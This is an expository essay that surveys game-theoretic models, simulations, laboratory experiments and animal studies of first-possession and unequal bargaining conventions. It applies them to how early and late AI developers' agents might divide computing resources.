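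A rule that shares an indivisible prize equally has to give each side equal chances or equal turns. Suppose agents can also name a fair lottery, a random draw that both sides observe and that gives each an equal chance of the block. Assume that any disagreement about the rule leads to a fight. With V = 2 and C = 4, a fight gives each side −1. Adding 1 to every payoff changes no decision, and a fight then gives each side 0. "Holder keeps" gives the holder 3 and the challenger 1, "newcomer takes" gives the holder 1 and the challenger 3, and the lottery gives each an average of 2. The lottery survives in the long run because ending it takes errors by two fifths of one side, whereas errors by a quarter of one side can end either possession rule.

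The equalising pressure therefore applies to indivisible resources only if agents can propose lotteries or taking turns. In Young's process, an unused rule is first tried by mistake, since an agent that errs may pick any available option. An agent whose software can only claim or release a block will never try a lottery this way. Designers can add the option, and a later section covers the rules they might add.

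### When agents deviate on purpose

With uniform errors, the agents whose mistakes overturn a convention are often the ones who lose by the change. In the previous example, the unequal terms of "holder keeps" give an incumbent 3 and a latecomer 1, the equal terms of the lottery give each of them 2, and disagreement gives both nothing. If there are 100 incumbents and 100 latecomers, the easiest way to end the unequal convention is for 34 incumbents to offer equal terms by mistake, and the easiest way to end the equal one is for 40 latecomers to accept unequal terms by mistake.

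Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, found this hard to reconcile with history, in which people at the bottom usually challenged unequal customs. Naidu and colleagues describe how seventeenth-century Quakers addressed everyone as "thou" regardless of rank, though the practice did not spread. Participants in experiments also deviate selectively. In one experiment that Hwang and colleagues cite, people departed from their best reply in 2.25% of choices when that reply was also the option they preferred, and in 20.85% when it was not.

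The working paper that preceded the article, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), sets out the model in detail. Agents tend to deviate towards the convention that would be better for their own group if everyone adopted it. This tendency can range from absent, when errors are uniform, to complete, when agents never deviate from the convention they prefer. The two groups can also differ in size, which changes the result.

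If all deviations are deliberate and the payoffs are the same, the unequal convention ends only if 60% of latecomers hold out for equal terms at about the same time, and the equal convention ends only if 67% of incumbents insist on unequal ones. With 100 agents in each group, ending the unequal convention takes 60 latecomers and ending the equal one takes 67 incumbents, so the equal convention lasts longer. With 300 latecomers and 100 incumbents, the numbers are 180 and 67, so the unequal convention lasts longer. With 100 incumbents, the switch happens at about 112 latecomers.

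The large group is at a disadvantage because a high proportion of its members will rarely deviate at the same time by chance. Ten coin tosses give six or more heads more than a third of the time, but a thousand tosses almost never give six hundred or more. Hwang and colleagues distinguish this from the familiar argument that members of large groups leave the work to others. In their model, latecomers are as willing to challenge the convention as incumbents are to defend their interests, and size only makes it less likely that enough latecomers act together.

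Where the equal convention is risk-dominant, as it is here, the unequal convention is stochastically stable only if deviation is deliberate enough and the subordinate group is large enough relative to the other group. Hwang and colleagues obtain a similar result when agents meet only their neighbours in a network, provided that most of the subordinate group's contacts are local while the elite's are wider. Such a network resembles a market in which a few cloud providers deal with everyone and each customer deals with one or two of them.

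#### Few incumbents, many latecomers

If a few early AI developers face many later ones, this model gives a reason to expect an unequal convention to last. A few incumbents can all happen to insist on better terms in the same week, but several thousand start-ups almost never will. The mechanism doesn't require the incumbents to be stronger or to conspire.

Large numbers of agents are a handicap only if the agents deviate independently, and copies of one AI system may not. A start-up that runs a thousand copies of its agent can change all of them with one update, so for this purpose it counts as one decision-maker. The handicap applies only if separate developers control the agents or if the agents' errors are unrelated. Likewise, if two developers own all the incumbent agents, it takes only two decisions to abandon an equal convention. Latecomers could also remove the handicap by coordinating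 openly through a trade association or a shared protocol, a possibility that Hwang and colleagues leave out of their model.

The expected wait for a convention to change also grows exponentially with the number of agents when each agent responds to the behaviour of the whole population. A rule that is not predicted to survive in the long run could therefore outlast every machine that follows it. Local interaction shortens the wait, and simulations give a better idea of its length.

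#### When mistakes are costly

*Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) reaches the opposite conclusion, that deliberate deviation makes the long-run outcome more equal. Its agents follow the logit rule, under which an agent is less likely to deviate the more it would lose by doing so. The agents also bargain over a surplus they can divide in many ways, and neither group is disadvantaged by being larger.

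Suppose that side A's payoff equals its share of the resource, and side B's payoff is the square root of its share, so that the first few units matter most to B. The long-run convention gives A about 67% of the resource if deviations are not deliberate and about 65% if they are. The two sides' payoffs would be equal if A received about 62%. Deliberate deviation therefore moves the outcome towards equal payoffs, but not far in this example.

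When deviations are not deliberate, members of the worse-off side sometimes shift the convention further against themselves. They have less to lose by deviating, so they deviate more often, and some of their deviations are offers to accept even less. If they deviate deliberately, they still do so more readily than the other side, but only to ask for more.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet's result differs from that of Hwang, Naidu and Bowles partly because an agent's stake affects how often it deviates. In the example with equal and unequal terms, a latecomer that holds out for equal terms risks a payoff of 1, while an incumbent that insists on unequal terms risks a payoff of 2. If deviations become rarer in proportion to the payoff at risk, the unequal convention lasts longer than the equal one only when there are more than about 2.2 latecomers for each incumbent, compared with 1.1 under equal error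 rates. (Neither paper makes this calculation, which combines the assumptions of both.) Greater numbers still weaken the latecomers, but they have less to lose by deviating, which offsets part of the effect.

Both kinds of error occur in software. One common way to train agents by trial and error is to have them pick a random action at a fixed rate, which corresponds to uniform errors. Ordinary bugs also occur regardless of what is at stake. Another training method makes an action less likely the worse its expected payoff, which corresponds to the logit rule. Whether latecomers' agents would wear down an unequal convention could therefore depend partly on how developers train them to explore. Naidu and colleagues call the tendency towards equality in such models "a rather model specific property", and that seems right.

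### When one side remembers more

Early AI systems may also be better informed, since they have more past contests to learn from. Bilancini and colleagues find that when one group samples more history than the other, which group benefits depends on whether the conflict is harsh (C is more than twice V) or mild (C is less than twice V).

Suppose the early systems sample 40 past contests, the latecomers sample 20, and the early systems are the holders. Both sides value the prize equally, and each loses C = 4 if it loses a fight.

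| Value of the prize | Errors needed to end "early systems keep" | Errors needed to end "latecomers take" | Convention that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 1 (harsh) | 10 | 5 | Early systems keep |
| V = 3 (mild) | 5 | 10 | Latecomers take |

In a harsh conflict, a convention changes most easily when the winning side meets a few unexpected fights and starts to yield. In a mild conflict, it changes most easily when the losing side meets a few unexpected concessions and starts to fight. In both cases, a side with a smaller sample needs fewer of these events to switch. When V is 2 and C is 4, the conflict is exactly on the boundary between harsh and mild, and a longer memory gives no advantage.

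An early developer's long records would therefore help it hold a resource that is not worth a ruinous fight, but hurt it in disputes over something very valuable where the loser gives up little more than the prize. The working paper also requires the two samples to differ enough, since small differences disappear when the model rounds to whole numbers of errors.

This advantage for the less informed side disappears if deviations are deliberate. Nobody then chooses to yield from a winning position, so only unexpected fights can change the convention, and the side that samples more is always less likely to give in after a few of them. Hwang and colleagues (2017) reach the same conclusion about groups that see more of the other side's behaviour. They suggest that men in traditional patriarchies moved about in public and saw the behaviour of many women, so they did not change their own when a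 few women broke with custom, while women confined to their households saw so few men that a handful of insistent ones could make them give up a custom they preferred.

For AI agents, access to records could therefore matter as much as the length of those records. If early developers keep their dispute logs private, their agents will react less to any single challenge than agents that have seen only a few contests. A log that everyone can read removes this difference, even for a new developer.

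A complete shared log can create another problem. Leaving errors aside, Bilancini and colleagues show that a population is certain to reach one of the two conventions if at least one side reads only part of the record. If both sides read all of it, they may never reach a convention, unless the thresholds take particular values. If both sides have always made the same moves, they see the same share of fights and act alike, fighting together until the log is full of fights and then yielding together. Agents that run the same model on the same data are unusually likely to get stuck like this. Reading a random sample of the log breaks the pattern because it lets one side change before the other.

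A population may also have no convention because the wasteful mixture of fighting and yielding can itself be stable. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) studies such populations. They have no possession rule to lock in, and early movers keep a block only when their challengers happen to yield or lose.

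## Simulations: how unequal groups arise and how long they last

Many bargaining models favour the equity norm in the long run, and simulations show what happens before a population reaches it. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) built a simulation that later researchers have often copied. They used it to study whether two groups that differ only in a meaningless visible mark could end up with unequal shares of property, and how long the inequality would last.

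### Dividing a prize between two groups

Two agents meet, and each demands 30, 50 or 70 percent of a prize. If the demands add up to 100 percent or less, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. A share can be a part of the prize or a chance of getting all of it. Axtell and colleagues point out that two people can divide a bus seat if each has an equal chance of sitting in it.

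Each agent remembers the demands of its last m opponents and expects the next opponent to behave like one of them picked at random. Suppose an agent remembers 20 opponents, of whom ten demanded 30, five demanded 50 and five demanded 70. Demanding 30 always succeeds and yields 30. Demanding 50 succeeds against fifteen of the twenty and yields 37.5 on average, while demanding 70 succeeds against ten and yields 35 on average. The agent therefore demands 50. With a small probability ε, it instead picks one of the three demands at random.

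When all the agents look alike, the population tends towards one of two patterns. Either everyone demands half the prize, or some agents demand 70% and others 30%, a state that Axtell and colleagues call fractious. Agents in a fractious state often clash or leave part of the prize unclaimed, so the average agent gets about a quarter of the prize instead of half. An agent that has never met an opponent demanding 50% has no reason to demand 50% itself, because demanding 70% succeeds against the same opponents and wins more. One fractious state lasted more than a billion periods, with each agent averaging one contest per period.

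Axtell and colleagues then ran the model with 50 agents tagged dark and 50 tagged light, with m = 20 and ε = 0.2. The tag has no effect on what an agent can do, but agents remember it along with each demand and can treat the two groups differently. From one starting state, all agents were splitting the prize equally after 150 periods. From another, after 225 periods, agents with the same tag split the prize equally, but when a dark agent met a light one, the dark agent took 70 and the light agent 30. From a third, after 260 periods, the dark agents had the advantage over the light ones and shared equally among themselves, while the light agents had not yet settled on a split among themselves.

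Light agents accept 30 because the dark agents they remember demanded 70, and asking for more would get them nothing. Dark agents demand 70 because the light agents they remember accepted 30. A challenger that yields to a holder is in the same position, but it may be the holder later. A light agent keeps its tag, so it stays on the losing side for as long as the convention lasts.

### Why an unequal pattern is hard to leave

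Axtell and colleagues measured how long ten agents take to get from constant dispute to equal shares. With ε = 0.1, the average wait is over 100,000 periods when agents remember 13 opponents and about a million when they remember 18. The wait also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

They did not measure exits from the unequal pattern between dark and light agents because exits were too rare to study. Even with only ten agents of each kind, m = 10 and ε = 0.1, they hardly ever saw one, although populations had taken about a thousand periods on average to leave the state of dispute.

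A rough calculation for the larger run, with 50 agents of each kind, shows why. Suppose all 20 opponents that a dark agent remembers were light. The dark agent stops demanding 70 once about six of them demanded 50. A light agent demands 50 by mistake in one contest in fifteen, so at any moment a dark agent has about one chance in 470 of remembering enough mistakes to switch. With 50 dark agents, one will be demanding 50 about a tenth of the time. But a light agent starts demanding 50 only when more than 12 of its 20 remembered opponents demanded 50 or less. For that to happen widely, more than half of the dark agents would have to switch at around the same time.

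### Whether inequality appears from nothing

Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011), in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, rebuilt the simulation and confirmed that waits grow with memory and population. They had more trouble reproducing its best-known result, the emergence of unequal groups. This never happened with 100 agents and a memory of 20, and they contacted Axtell to make sure they were using the same decision rule. Unequal groups appeared once they cut the population to 20 agents and, in the runs they show, the memory to five contests, but even then the chances were low.

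The starting memories probably explain this. If an agent remembers equal numbers of the three demands, demanding 50 yields 33.3 on average, demanding 30 yields 30 and demanding 70 yields 23.3. So most agents with random memories begin by demanding 50, which gives their opponents more reason to do the same. A memory of five contests is more often lopsided than a memory of twenty, and lopsided memories are less likely to cancel out in a group of ten than in a larger group.

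Poza and colleagues then had agents reply only to the most common demand they remembered, and unequal groups appeared much more often. Under that rule, a random memory is as likely to lead an agent to demand 30 or 70 as 50, so the population no longer starts out leaning towards equal shares. Which rule AI agents would resemble depends on how they store past demands. An agent that counts every demand in a log is close to the original model, while one that keeps a short note such as "these agents usually ask for 70" is closer to the modified version.

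Weisbuch's *Persistence of discrimination* (2018) replaced the list of past opponents with a simpler way of learning. Each agent keeps a score for each of the three demands. After a contest, it shrinks all three scores by 5 percent, then adds its payoff to the score of the demand it made. The higher a demand's score, the more likely the agent is to make that demand.

Weisbuch simulated two groups of 100 agents, starting one with neutral scores and varying the starting scores of the other. When the second group started with a preference for demanding 70, its members kept demanding 70 and the neutral group learned to accept 30. This never happened from unbiased random starts. He concluded that this kind of learning can strengthen and sustain discrimination but does not create it, and he noted that discrimination has often outlasted the wars and invasions that caused it. He also never saw the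 state of constant dispute, and suspected that the fixed error rate in the original model had produced it.

How much this weakens the original claim depends on what counts as an unbiased start. If every agent draws its own habits at random, the differences average out in a large group, and both groups begin close to neutral. In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner instead drew a random starting mix of demands for each group, so one group could begin with a strong leaning that the other lacked, and unequal outcomes did arise. Bruner's assumption fits AI agents better, because thousands of copies of one model share the same initial habits, and any difference between two developers' training applies to every copy.

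Cochran and O'Connor (2019), in *Inequality and inequity in the emergence of conventions*, went further than Bruner and found that unfair conventions between identical groups were more likely than fair ones in most of their models. Their agents first divide the work of producing something and then divide the product. Unfair conventions are more likely partly because reward matches effort in only three of the game's nine stable arrangements.

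### An early lead as a biased start

Early movers that have had a resource to themselves for months will have learned that large demands succeed, while latecomers will arrive with no record or with a record of early systems refusing to share. Weisbuch's groups started from this kind of difference, and they became and stayed unequal. His version therefore weakens the claim that classes appear from a neutral start, but it supports the claim that a head start lasts.

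But his agents may hold on to a lead more firmly than real ones would. With his settings, and payoffs measured as fractions of the prize, the score of a demand that always succeeds settles at 20 times its payoff, which is 14 for agents that get 70 and 6 for agents that get 30. An agent that gets 30 then tries another demand about once in 80,000 contests, and one that gets 70 does so about once in 700 billion. When an agent that usually gets 30 asks for 50, it meets an opponent that demands 70, gets nothing and goes back to 30. Software with ordinary bugs, or with any deliberate exploration, would try other demands far more often.

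Agents also have to be able to tell who had the head start. Axtell and colleagues found that when agents cannot tell each other apart, equal division is the only settled norm, although constant dispute can last a long time. If the marketplace hid which developer each agent worked for, latecomers' agents could not defer to early movers' agents as a group.

### Group size and speed of learning

A group may also get less simply because it is small. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, ran simulations like those of Axtell and colleagues with groups of different sizes. If 10 agents in a population of 100 belong to the smaller group, each of them meets the larger group in about nine contests out of ten, while each member of the larger group meets the smaller one in about one out of ten. The smaller group therefore learns about the larger group roughly nine times as fast as the larger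 group learns about it.

Learning quickly can put a group at a disadvantage in bargaining. O'Connor compares this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, since only the other driver can then swerve. The slower group is like the driver without a wheel, because it keeps making the same demands while the faster group adjusts to them.

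Whether learning fast hurts a group depends on which demand its members try first. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and opponents make each of three demands equally often. If the demands are 4, 5 and 6, asking for 4 yields 4 on average, asking for 5 yields 3.3 and asking for 6 yields 2. Fast learners start by asking for 4, and the slower group then learns to ask for 6. If the demands are 1, 5 and 9, asking for 1 yields only 1, so fast learners ask for more and the slower group gives way. O'Connor's simulations fit this pattern, as the larger group tended to do better when the low demand was 3 or 4 and the smaller group when it was 1 or 2.

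Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, ran the same kind of test on the Hawk-Dove game, with 200 agents in two groups. When agents started without a bias towards fighting or yielding, the larger group tended to win if the harm from fighting was large compared with the value of the prize, and the smaller group if it was small. When agents started more inclined to fight, the larger group gained.

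Group size here means the number of agents in the contests. Three early developers that run a million agents in total are a larger group than a thousand start-ups that run fewer. Where fights are very damaging, having most of the agents could help early movers establish a convention in their favour. Once a convention exists, being the larger group can become a disadvantage, as in the models of deliberate deviation.

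Among AI agents, learning speed need not depend on group size. A developer can deploy a model that does not change between updates, so its agents will make the same demands whatever happens, and rivals' agents that learn from every contest will adapt to them. The effect depends on each side learning mainly from its own contests. According to Amadae and Watts, Bruner found no advantage for either group when every agent responded to the average behaviour of the whole other group in each round. A log of disputes that all agents can read would bring them close to that condition.

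### Land claims and punishment

The agents in these bargaining models compete for a new prize each time and never own anything. Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001), in *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes*, simulated something closer to first possession. Their runs began with 400 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells where sugar grows. Agents move around, collect sugar, use a fixed amount each step, and reproduce. They die when they run out of sugar or reach a maximum age. An agent can mark an unmarked cell, and the mark disappears when the agent dies.

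Some agents have a trait that makes them mark cells and take no sugar from cells that other agents have marked. Agents without the trait take sugar wherever they find it. Parents pass the trait to their offspring, and it can also spread between neighbours.

When nobody respected marks, the population usually died out within 2,000 steps unless the agents needed very little sugar. When everyone respected them, the population survived much more often in harsh conditions, because sugar had time to grow back before anyone collected it. An agent that needed two units per step could live off two cells of its own by moving back and forth between them. Respecting marks also wasted some sugar, since nobody else collected it while an owner was away. When agents needed the least sugar, the grid supported about 150 more of them if nobody respected marks.

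The rule benefited everyone when all agents respected marks, but when only half did so at the start, the population did as badly as if none had. Agents that took other agents' sugar did better in the short run and had more offspring, so the respectful trait died out in all but two of the runs. The population often died out afterwards.

Punishment could reverse this. Flentge and colleagues let respectful agents remove four units of sugar from any violator they saw, without losing any themselves. The rule then became established much more often, particularly when agents could see far and so caught more violations. In another set of runs, each punishment took twelve units from the violator and four from the punisher. Agents that respected marks but did not punish then did better than the punishers. Punishment became rarer, and once it was rare enough, respect for marks declined too.

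Punishment should be easier among AI agents that share a cloud platform, because everyone can see every violation in a log and the operator can easily suspend an account. Where no operator has that power, somebody has to spend resources on enforcement, and those who already hold the most have the most to gain from doing so.

These runs provide little evidence about whether a particular holder would keep its lead, because every claim ends when its owner dies. Flentge and colleagues describe two relevant earlier simulations. Conte and Castelfranchi found that a norm under which agents owned the food near them reduced both fighting and inequality. Saam and Harrer then found that the norm increased inequality when inheritance was unequal and food grew back in a way that favoured the stronger agents. AI developers look more like the agents in the second simulation, because what they already hold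 helps them acquire more.

### How long AI agents would have to wait

Axtell and colleagues doubted that a wait of a million interactions per agent was relevant to human societies, because people could never have that many. A person who bargained ten times a day would need about 274 years. A software agent would need less than two years if it bargained once a minute, and about twelve days if it bargained once a second. Judging by speed alone, software agents could within a few weeks reach the equal division that theory predicts in the long run.

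But the figure of a million is for ten agents that each remember 18 opponents, and for escape from constant dispute, which is easier than escape from inequality between groups. The wait shrinks in proportion to the speed of contests but grows exponentially with memory. Axtell and colleagues' figures imply that it grows about tenfold for every five additional contests an agent remembers. Going from one contest a day to one a second divides the wait by 86,400, but remembering about 25 more contests cancels the gain. The trend rests on only two data points, but if it continued, ten agents that each remembered 50 contests would need about 2.5 trillion periods, or some 80,000 years at one contest a second.

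Reliability has a similar effect. In the earlier calculation, a dark agent had one chance in 470 of remembering enough mistakes to offer equal shares. That chance falls to about one in 25,000 if ε drops from 0.2 to 0.1, or to about one in 30,000 if the agent's memory doubles to 40 contests instead. Developers want agents with good memories and few errors, and both make agents less likely to abandon an unequal convention by accident.

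Some features of AI systems would shorten the time a population takes to reach equal shares. One is that agents that start each session with a blank memory will have seen only a few contests. But starting with no memories can also cause delay. Poza and colleagues found that agents that began with no experience and built up a memory over time took longer to reach equal shares than agents that started with a full set of random memories. After one or two contests, an agent is likely to have seen only a high or a low demand, and replying to it pushes the population towards dispute.

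The structure of the market also matters. Axtell and colleagues note that a change can begin in a small area when agents deal mostly with their neighbours. Poza and colleagues put 100 agents on a grid with the two groups in separate zones, so that they met along two borders. The borders settled independently. In some runs the groups got equal shares on one border but not the other, and in others each group got the larger share on one border.

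All these waiting times assume that change comes from accidents. Agents that changed their demands together could overturn the convention in a few contests. Suppose each agent remembers its last 20 opponents from the other group, and every light agent began to demand 50 on the same day. Leaving random errors aside, a dark agent would do better to accept equal shares after meeting six of them. Each light agent would lose 30 in each of those six contests and gain 20 in every later one, so it would recover its losses after nine more. Dark agents could end equal shares the same way, but each would lose 50 in each of nine contests and need another 23 to recover.

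## Experiments with people and observations of animals

In the simulations, a meaningless mark could divide a population into a group that took most of the prize and a group that accepted the rest. People playing for real money also split this way, and quickly. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, recruited 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, for a Hawk-Dove game. When two fighters met, each lost 2 Australian dollars, and when two yielders met, each got 1. When a fighter met a yielder, the fighter got 2 and the yielder got nothing. These payoffs correspond to V = 2 and C = 6, so in theory players without a cue should fight a third of the time.

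### One colour comes to dominate

In 24 of the 32 sessions, each player drew a red or a blue card from a pack that the experimenter had shuffled in full view, and kept that colour for all 64 rounds. The software paired players anonymously and never matched the same two people twice in a row. It told players only their opponent's colour, and after each round it showed how often reds and blues had fought. Half of all meetings were between players of the same colour.

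Sixteen of these sessions began with 32 rounds of Hawk-Dove. In 15 of them, one colour came to fight and the other to yield when the two met, and this pattern had settled by about round 16 on average. Blue dominated nine times and red six, which fits the idea that small accidents in the early rounds decided which colour dominated. For the last 32 rounds the experimenters added a third option to the game. In all 15 sessions the colour that had dominated the first game also dominated the second.

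Players without colours fought about half the time instead of a third. Where Hawk-Dove came first, they averaged 13 cents a round, against 36 cents in the coloured sessions. Even the losing colour made roughly 20 cents. This complicates the earlier arithmetic, in which an agent that is always the challenger loses from the rule, because it assumed that agents without a cue would fight no more than theory predicts. But some of the losing colour's 20 cents came from rounds before the convention had settled. Under a complete convention, that colour would get nothing from meeting the other colour and about 20 cents from each meeting with its own, or 10 cents on average, slightly less than the players without colours made.

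#### How the losing colour behaved among themselves

The third option was to cooperate. Two cooperators got 3 dollars each, but a player who fought a cooperator got 4 and cost the cooperator 1. Because fighting pays better against a cooperator, standard theory predicts that cooperation will die out. In the last 11 rounds, the players' choices depended heavily on who had met whom:

| Who met | Both fought | One fought, one yielded | Both cooperated |
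|---|---|---|---|
| Two players of the dominant colour | 51% | 9% | 4% |
| Two players of the losing colour | 2% | 4% | 90% |
| One of each | 8% | 81% | 0.5% |
| Any two players, where no colour dominated | 22% | 6% | 8% |

Players of the losing colour cooperated with each other almost every time, which nearly made up for what they lost to the dominant colour. Over the second game they averaged 71 cents a round and the dominant colour about 76, even though a meeting between the colours paid the dominant player about $1.36 and the other 40 cents. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis suggest that the first game may have taught the two colours different ideas of what they were owed, so that only the losing colour saw an equal outcome as fair. Another possibility is that shared bad luck made the losing colour think of themselves as a group.

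Latecomers among AI developers might likewise do well by dealing with each other, but the experiment's design favoured that strategy. The software guaranteed that half of each player's meetings were with players of their own colour, and cooperation created extra money. Two latecomers that both need the same block of computing time cannot create a similar surplus by cooperating.

The order of the games also mattered. Eight coloured sessions started with the three-option game, and one colour became dominant during that game in only one session. When these groups moved on to plain Hawk-Dove, one colour became dominant in four of the eight. People who had first played a game with an attractive equal outcome were therefore slower to build an unequal convention, or never built one.

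Of all the laboratory evidence, this experiment bears most directly on whether a particular group's advantage persists. Nobody could change colour, so role persistence was as high as possible, and the advantage survived a change of game. Strength can't explain the advantage, because colours were assigned from a shuffled pack. But neither colour arrived first or held anything, so the experiment shows that an arbitrary difference can produce a lasting advantage, not that people prefer first arrivals. The experiment was also short, with 64 rounds in one sitting. The running totals on the screen probably helped each colour settle on a role, much as a public log of disputes would.

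### When foragers respect the first arrival

In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) studied possession itself in a virtual world they built, where people steered avatars, collected food items they could exchange for cash, and could fight over the food. According to the working paper, *Mine and Thine*, ten participants shared the environment. Nobody told them who owned what.

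The experimenters varied only where the food was. The avatar that arrived first was more likely to win a dispute when food grew in patches, but not when it was spread evenly, and costly fights were rare in the even condition. An ownership convention therefore appeared where fighting was a problem, as the Hawk-Dove argument predicts. Someone who can find food anywhere has little reason to fight for a particular spot or learn a rule about it. Large computing clusters and grid connections resemble the patches, since much of the value is in a few places that only some can occupy.

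These results concern whether a rule emerges. An avatar that was first at one patch could be late at the next, so there was no permanent class of holders. The result also leaves some doubt about why first arrivals won. Players reached patches by their own efforts, so those who got there first may also have been quicker or keener fighters. The card draw in the Sydney experiment removes that doubt.

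Laboratory sessions rarely last more than an hour or two, and many experiments reassign roles to be fair to participants. Researchers can therefore more easily observe a convention forming, but they can almost never observe an advantage that lasts for years. Random pairing in the Sydney game also kept players from taking turns with a regular partner, an alternative that a later section covers.

### Children and the first owner of a toy

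In *Determining who owns what*, Friedman and Neary (2008) investigated whether preschool children assume that the first person to possess an object owns it, even if someone else has it later. If a boy plays with a ball and then a girl plays with it, children as young as two tend to judge that the ball is the boy's.

Under the first-possession rule among agents, the girl would keep the ball because she is holding it now, whereas the children's rule returns it to the boy even though he no longer has it. The children's rule would be better for early movers, since an agent that lost a resource through a crash or a missed renewal would still have the stronger claim to it.

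The children's rule is weaker than it appears. Blake and Harris (2009) describe two of Friedman and Neary's experiments in which three- and four-year-olds could not tell whether a toy that one character gave to another belonged to the giver or the recipient. The children usually chose the recipient if the toy was in a wrapped box, but Blake and Harris point out that they may think a wrapped birthday present belongs to the birthday child from the start. Blake and Harris also mention that only 65% of five-year-olds said that someone who had bought an object from a shopkeeper could take it home.

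Friedman later revised the explanation. In *First possession, history, and young children's ownership judgments*, Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues report two experiments, the first with 85 children aged three to five. They conclude that children infer ownership by reasoning about an object's history, not directly from first possession, and that knowing who used the object first is often the best clue to what happened before the story began. For example, someone who plays with a ball first has probably brought it along. On this account, first possession is evidence of ownership, and better evidence can override it.

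The bias also fades with age. The psychologists Noles and Keil tested children aged seven to ten with a wider range of transfers and found that seven- and eight-year-olds still favoured the first possessor, while older children did not. Adults keep a milder version of the bias. Friedman and Neary argue in *First Possession Beyond the Law* that adults and young children both start by assuming that the first person known to possess an object owns it, and that property law contains a similar principle. In 2008 it was an open question whether children learn this assumption from remarks like "she had it first" or are born with it, according to *How two-year-olds work out who owns what*, a summary of the original study.

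These findings all come from judgements about toys in short stories, where the child loses nothing by respecting a claim. They suggest why people would find a first-possession rule natural and easy to teach, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people who had gone without for years would keep respecting the claim.

### The butterfly that seemed to respect ownership

The speckled wood butterfly was for decades biologists' favourite example of a pure first-possession rule, and Grafen used it to show that such a rule can last even when no individual holds a place for long. Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, interviewed the zoologist Nick Davies, who had studied the species for five weeks in a wood near Oxford in 1976. Some males perch in patches of sunlight and watch for passing females, while others patrol the treetops. When a second male flew down to an occupied patch,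 the two spiralled around each other for a few seconds and the newcomer left.

Davies caught the resident in a net, waited until another male had settled in the patch, and then released the first one. The new occupant won every time, even after only a minute or two in a patch the former resident had held for hours. To check whether time in the net had weakened the former residents, Davies also released some onto empty patches, and they soon took possession again. In about five cases he slipped a second male into an occupied patch without the resident noticing. When the two finally met, both had reason to act as the owner, and they fought far harder than usual.

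Davies originally interpreted the rule as strong but the individual holder's advantage as negligible. A male that lost his patch for a few minutes had no better claim to it than any stranger, and patches came free so often that most males from the treetops eventually got one. Other papers, including *Zebra Spiders May Use Uncorrelated Asymmetries to Settle Contests*, soon cited the study as support for the idea that animals can settle contests by an arbitrary cue. Takeuchi (2016), in *Agonistic display or courtship behavior*, suspects that biologists accepted it because they could think of no other way for animals without weapons to settle a dispute.

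#### Later studies of the same species

Later observations conflicted with earlier ones. Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, filmed males fighting aggressively over sunspots. Encounters averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days, then became shorter. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, write that when an owner left his patch for a while and another male moved in, the previous owner usually came back and won it. Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, concluded that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this species. They proposed that more aggressive males accumulate as residents, and that winning makes a male more likely to win again.

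Strong animals also ended up with most of the territories in the model of Kokko and colleagues. Where that happens, residents will win most of their contests even if no animal cares who arrived first. Researchers can test whether strength or a convention decides these contests by removing a resident, letting a weaker male settle, and then returning the first one. The new occupant will win if the animals follow a convention, and the original resident will win if strength decides.

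Behaviour seems to decide contests between males more than size does. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that males with higher scores for activity and exploration won more often, while age and body form made little difference. Motivation matters too, since males in a large outdoor cage experiment described by Leimar and McNamara persisted longer in contests over a territory if they had recently met females near it. Such persistence can bring more matings. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) found in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly* that residents mated about twice as often as males without a territory.

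Takeuchi doubts that these encounters are fights. Butterflies have nothing to injure each other with and may not be able to tell a flying male from a flying female. He argues that each male chases the other because it might be a receptive female, and leaves once that seems too unlikely. If he is right, the species is poor evidence about ownership in either direction. Size does not explain much across species either. In Takeuchi's review, owners were larger than intruders in seven butterfly species and smaller in one, and researchers found no difference in about as many others.

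Davies now thinks he accepted the arbitrary-cue explanation too quickly. He told Sridhar that residents probably differ from intruders in some real ability, and that intruders gave up so fast in 1976 because patches were plentiful and another would soon come free. Where patches are scarcer, he said, contests escalate. That is consistent with the desperado effect, and so is Leimar and McNamara's example of newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because only one can inherit the colony.

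### What changes if residents win by strength or motivation

The reinterpretation of the butterfly contests reverses what they suggest about lock-in. On the old account, the rule persisted, but any holder could lose his territory by leaving for a few minutes. On the newer one, there may be no rule, but a particular male keeps his advantage after an interruption because he brings it back with him. Grafen called this respect for owners, and it does not depend on any convention.

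The test is much easier to run in software than with a net. An operator could run the same pair of agents many times, randomly choosing which one gets the reservation first each time. If the outcome changes with the reservation, the agents are following a convention. If the same agent wins regardless of which one reserves first, its advantage comes from something else.

In other animals, several factors together affect who wins a contest. Umbers, Osborne and Keogh (2012), in *The Effects of Residency and Body Size on Contest Initiation and Outcome*, staged contests between tawny dragons, an Australian lizard, and varied their relative size and which animal was the resident. Size, residency and starting the contest all affected who won, and residency was the best predictor of who started it.

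Possession can also make holders better able to defend what they hold. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, Krebs removed resident pairs of birds from their territories and released them after replacement pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to defeat the former residents. The fights were longer and more often physical than ordinary disputes, and their severity increased with the replacements' time on the territory up to a point, then decreased.

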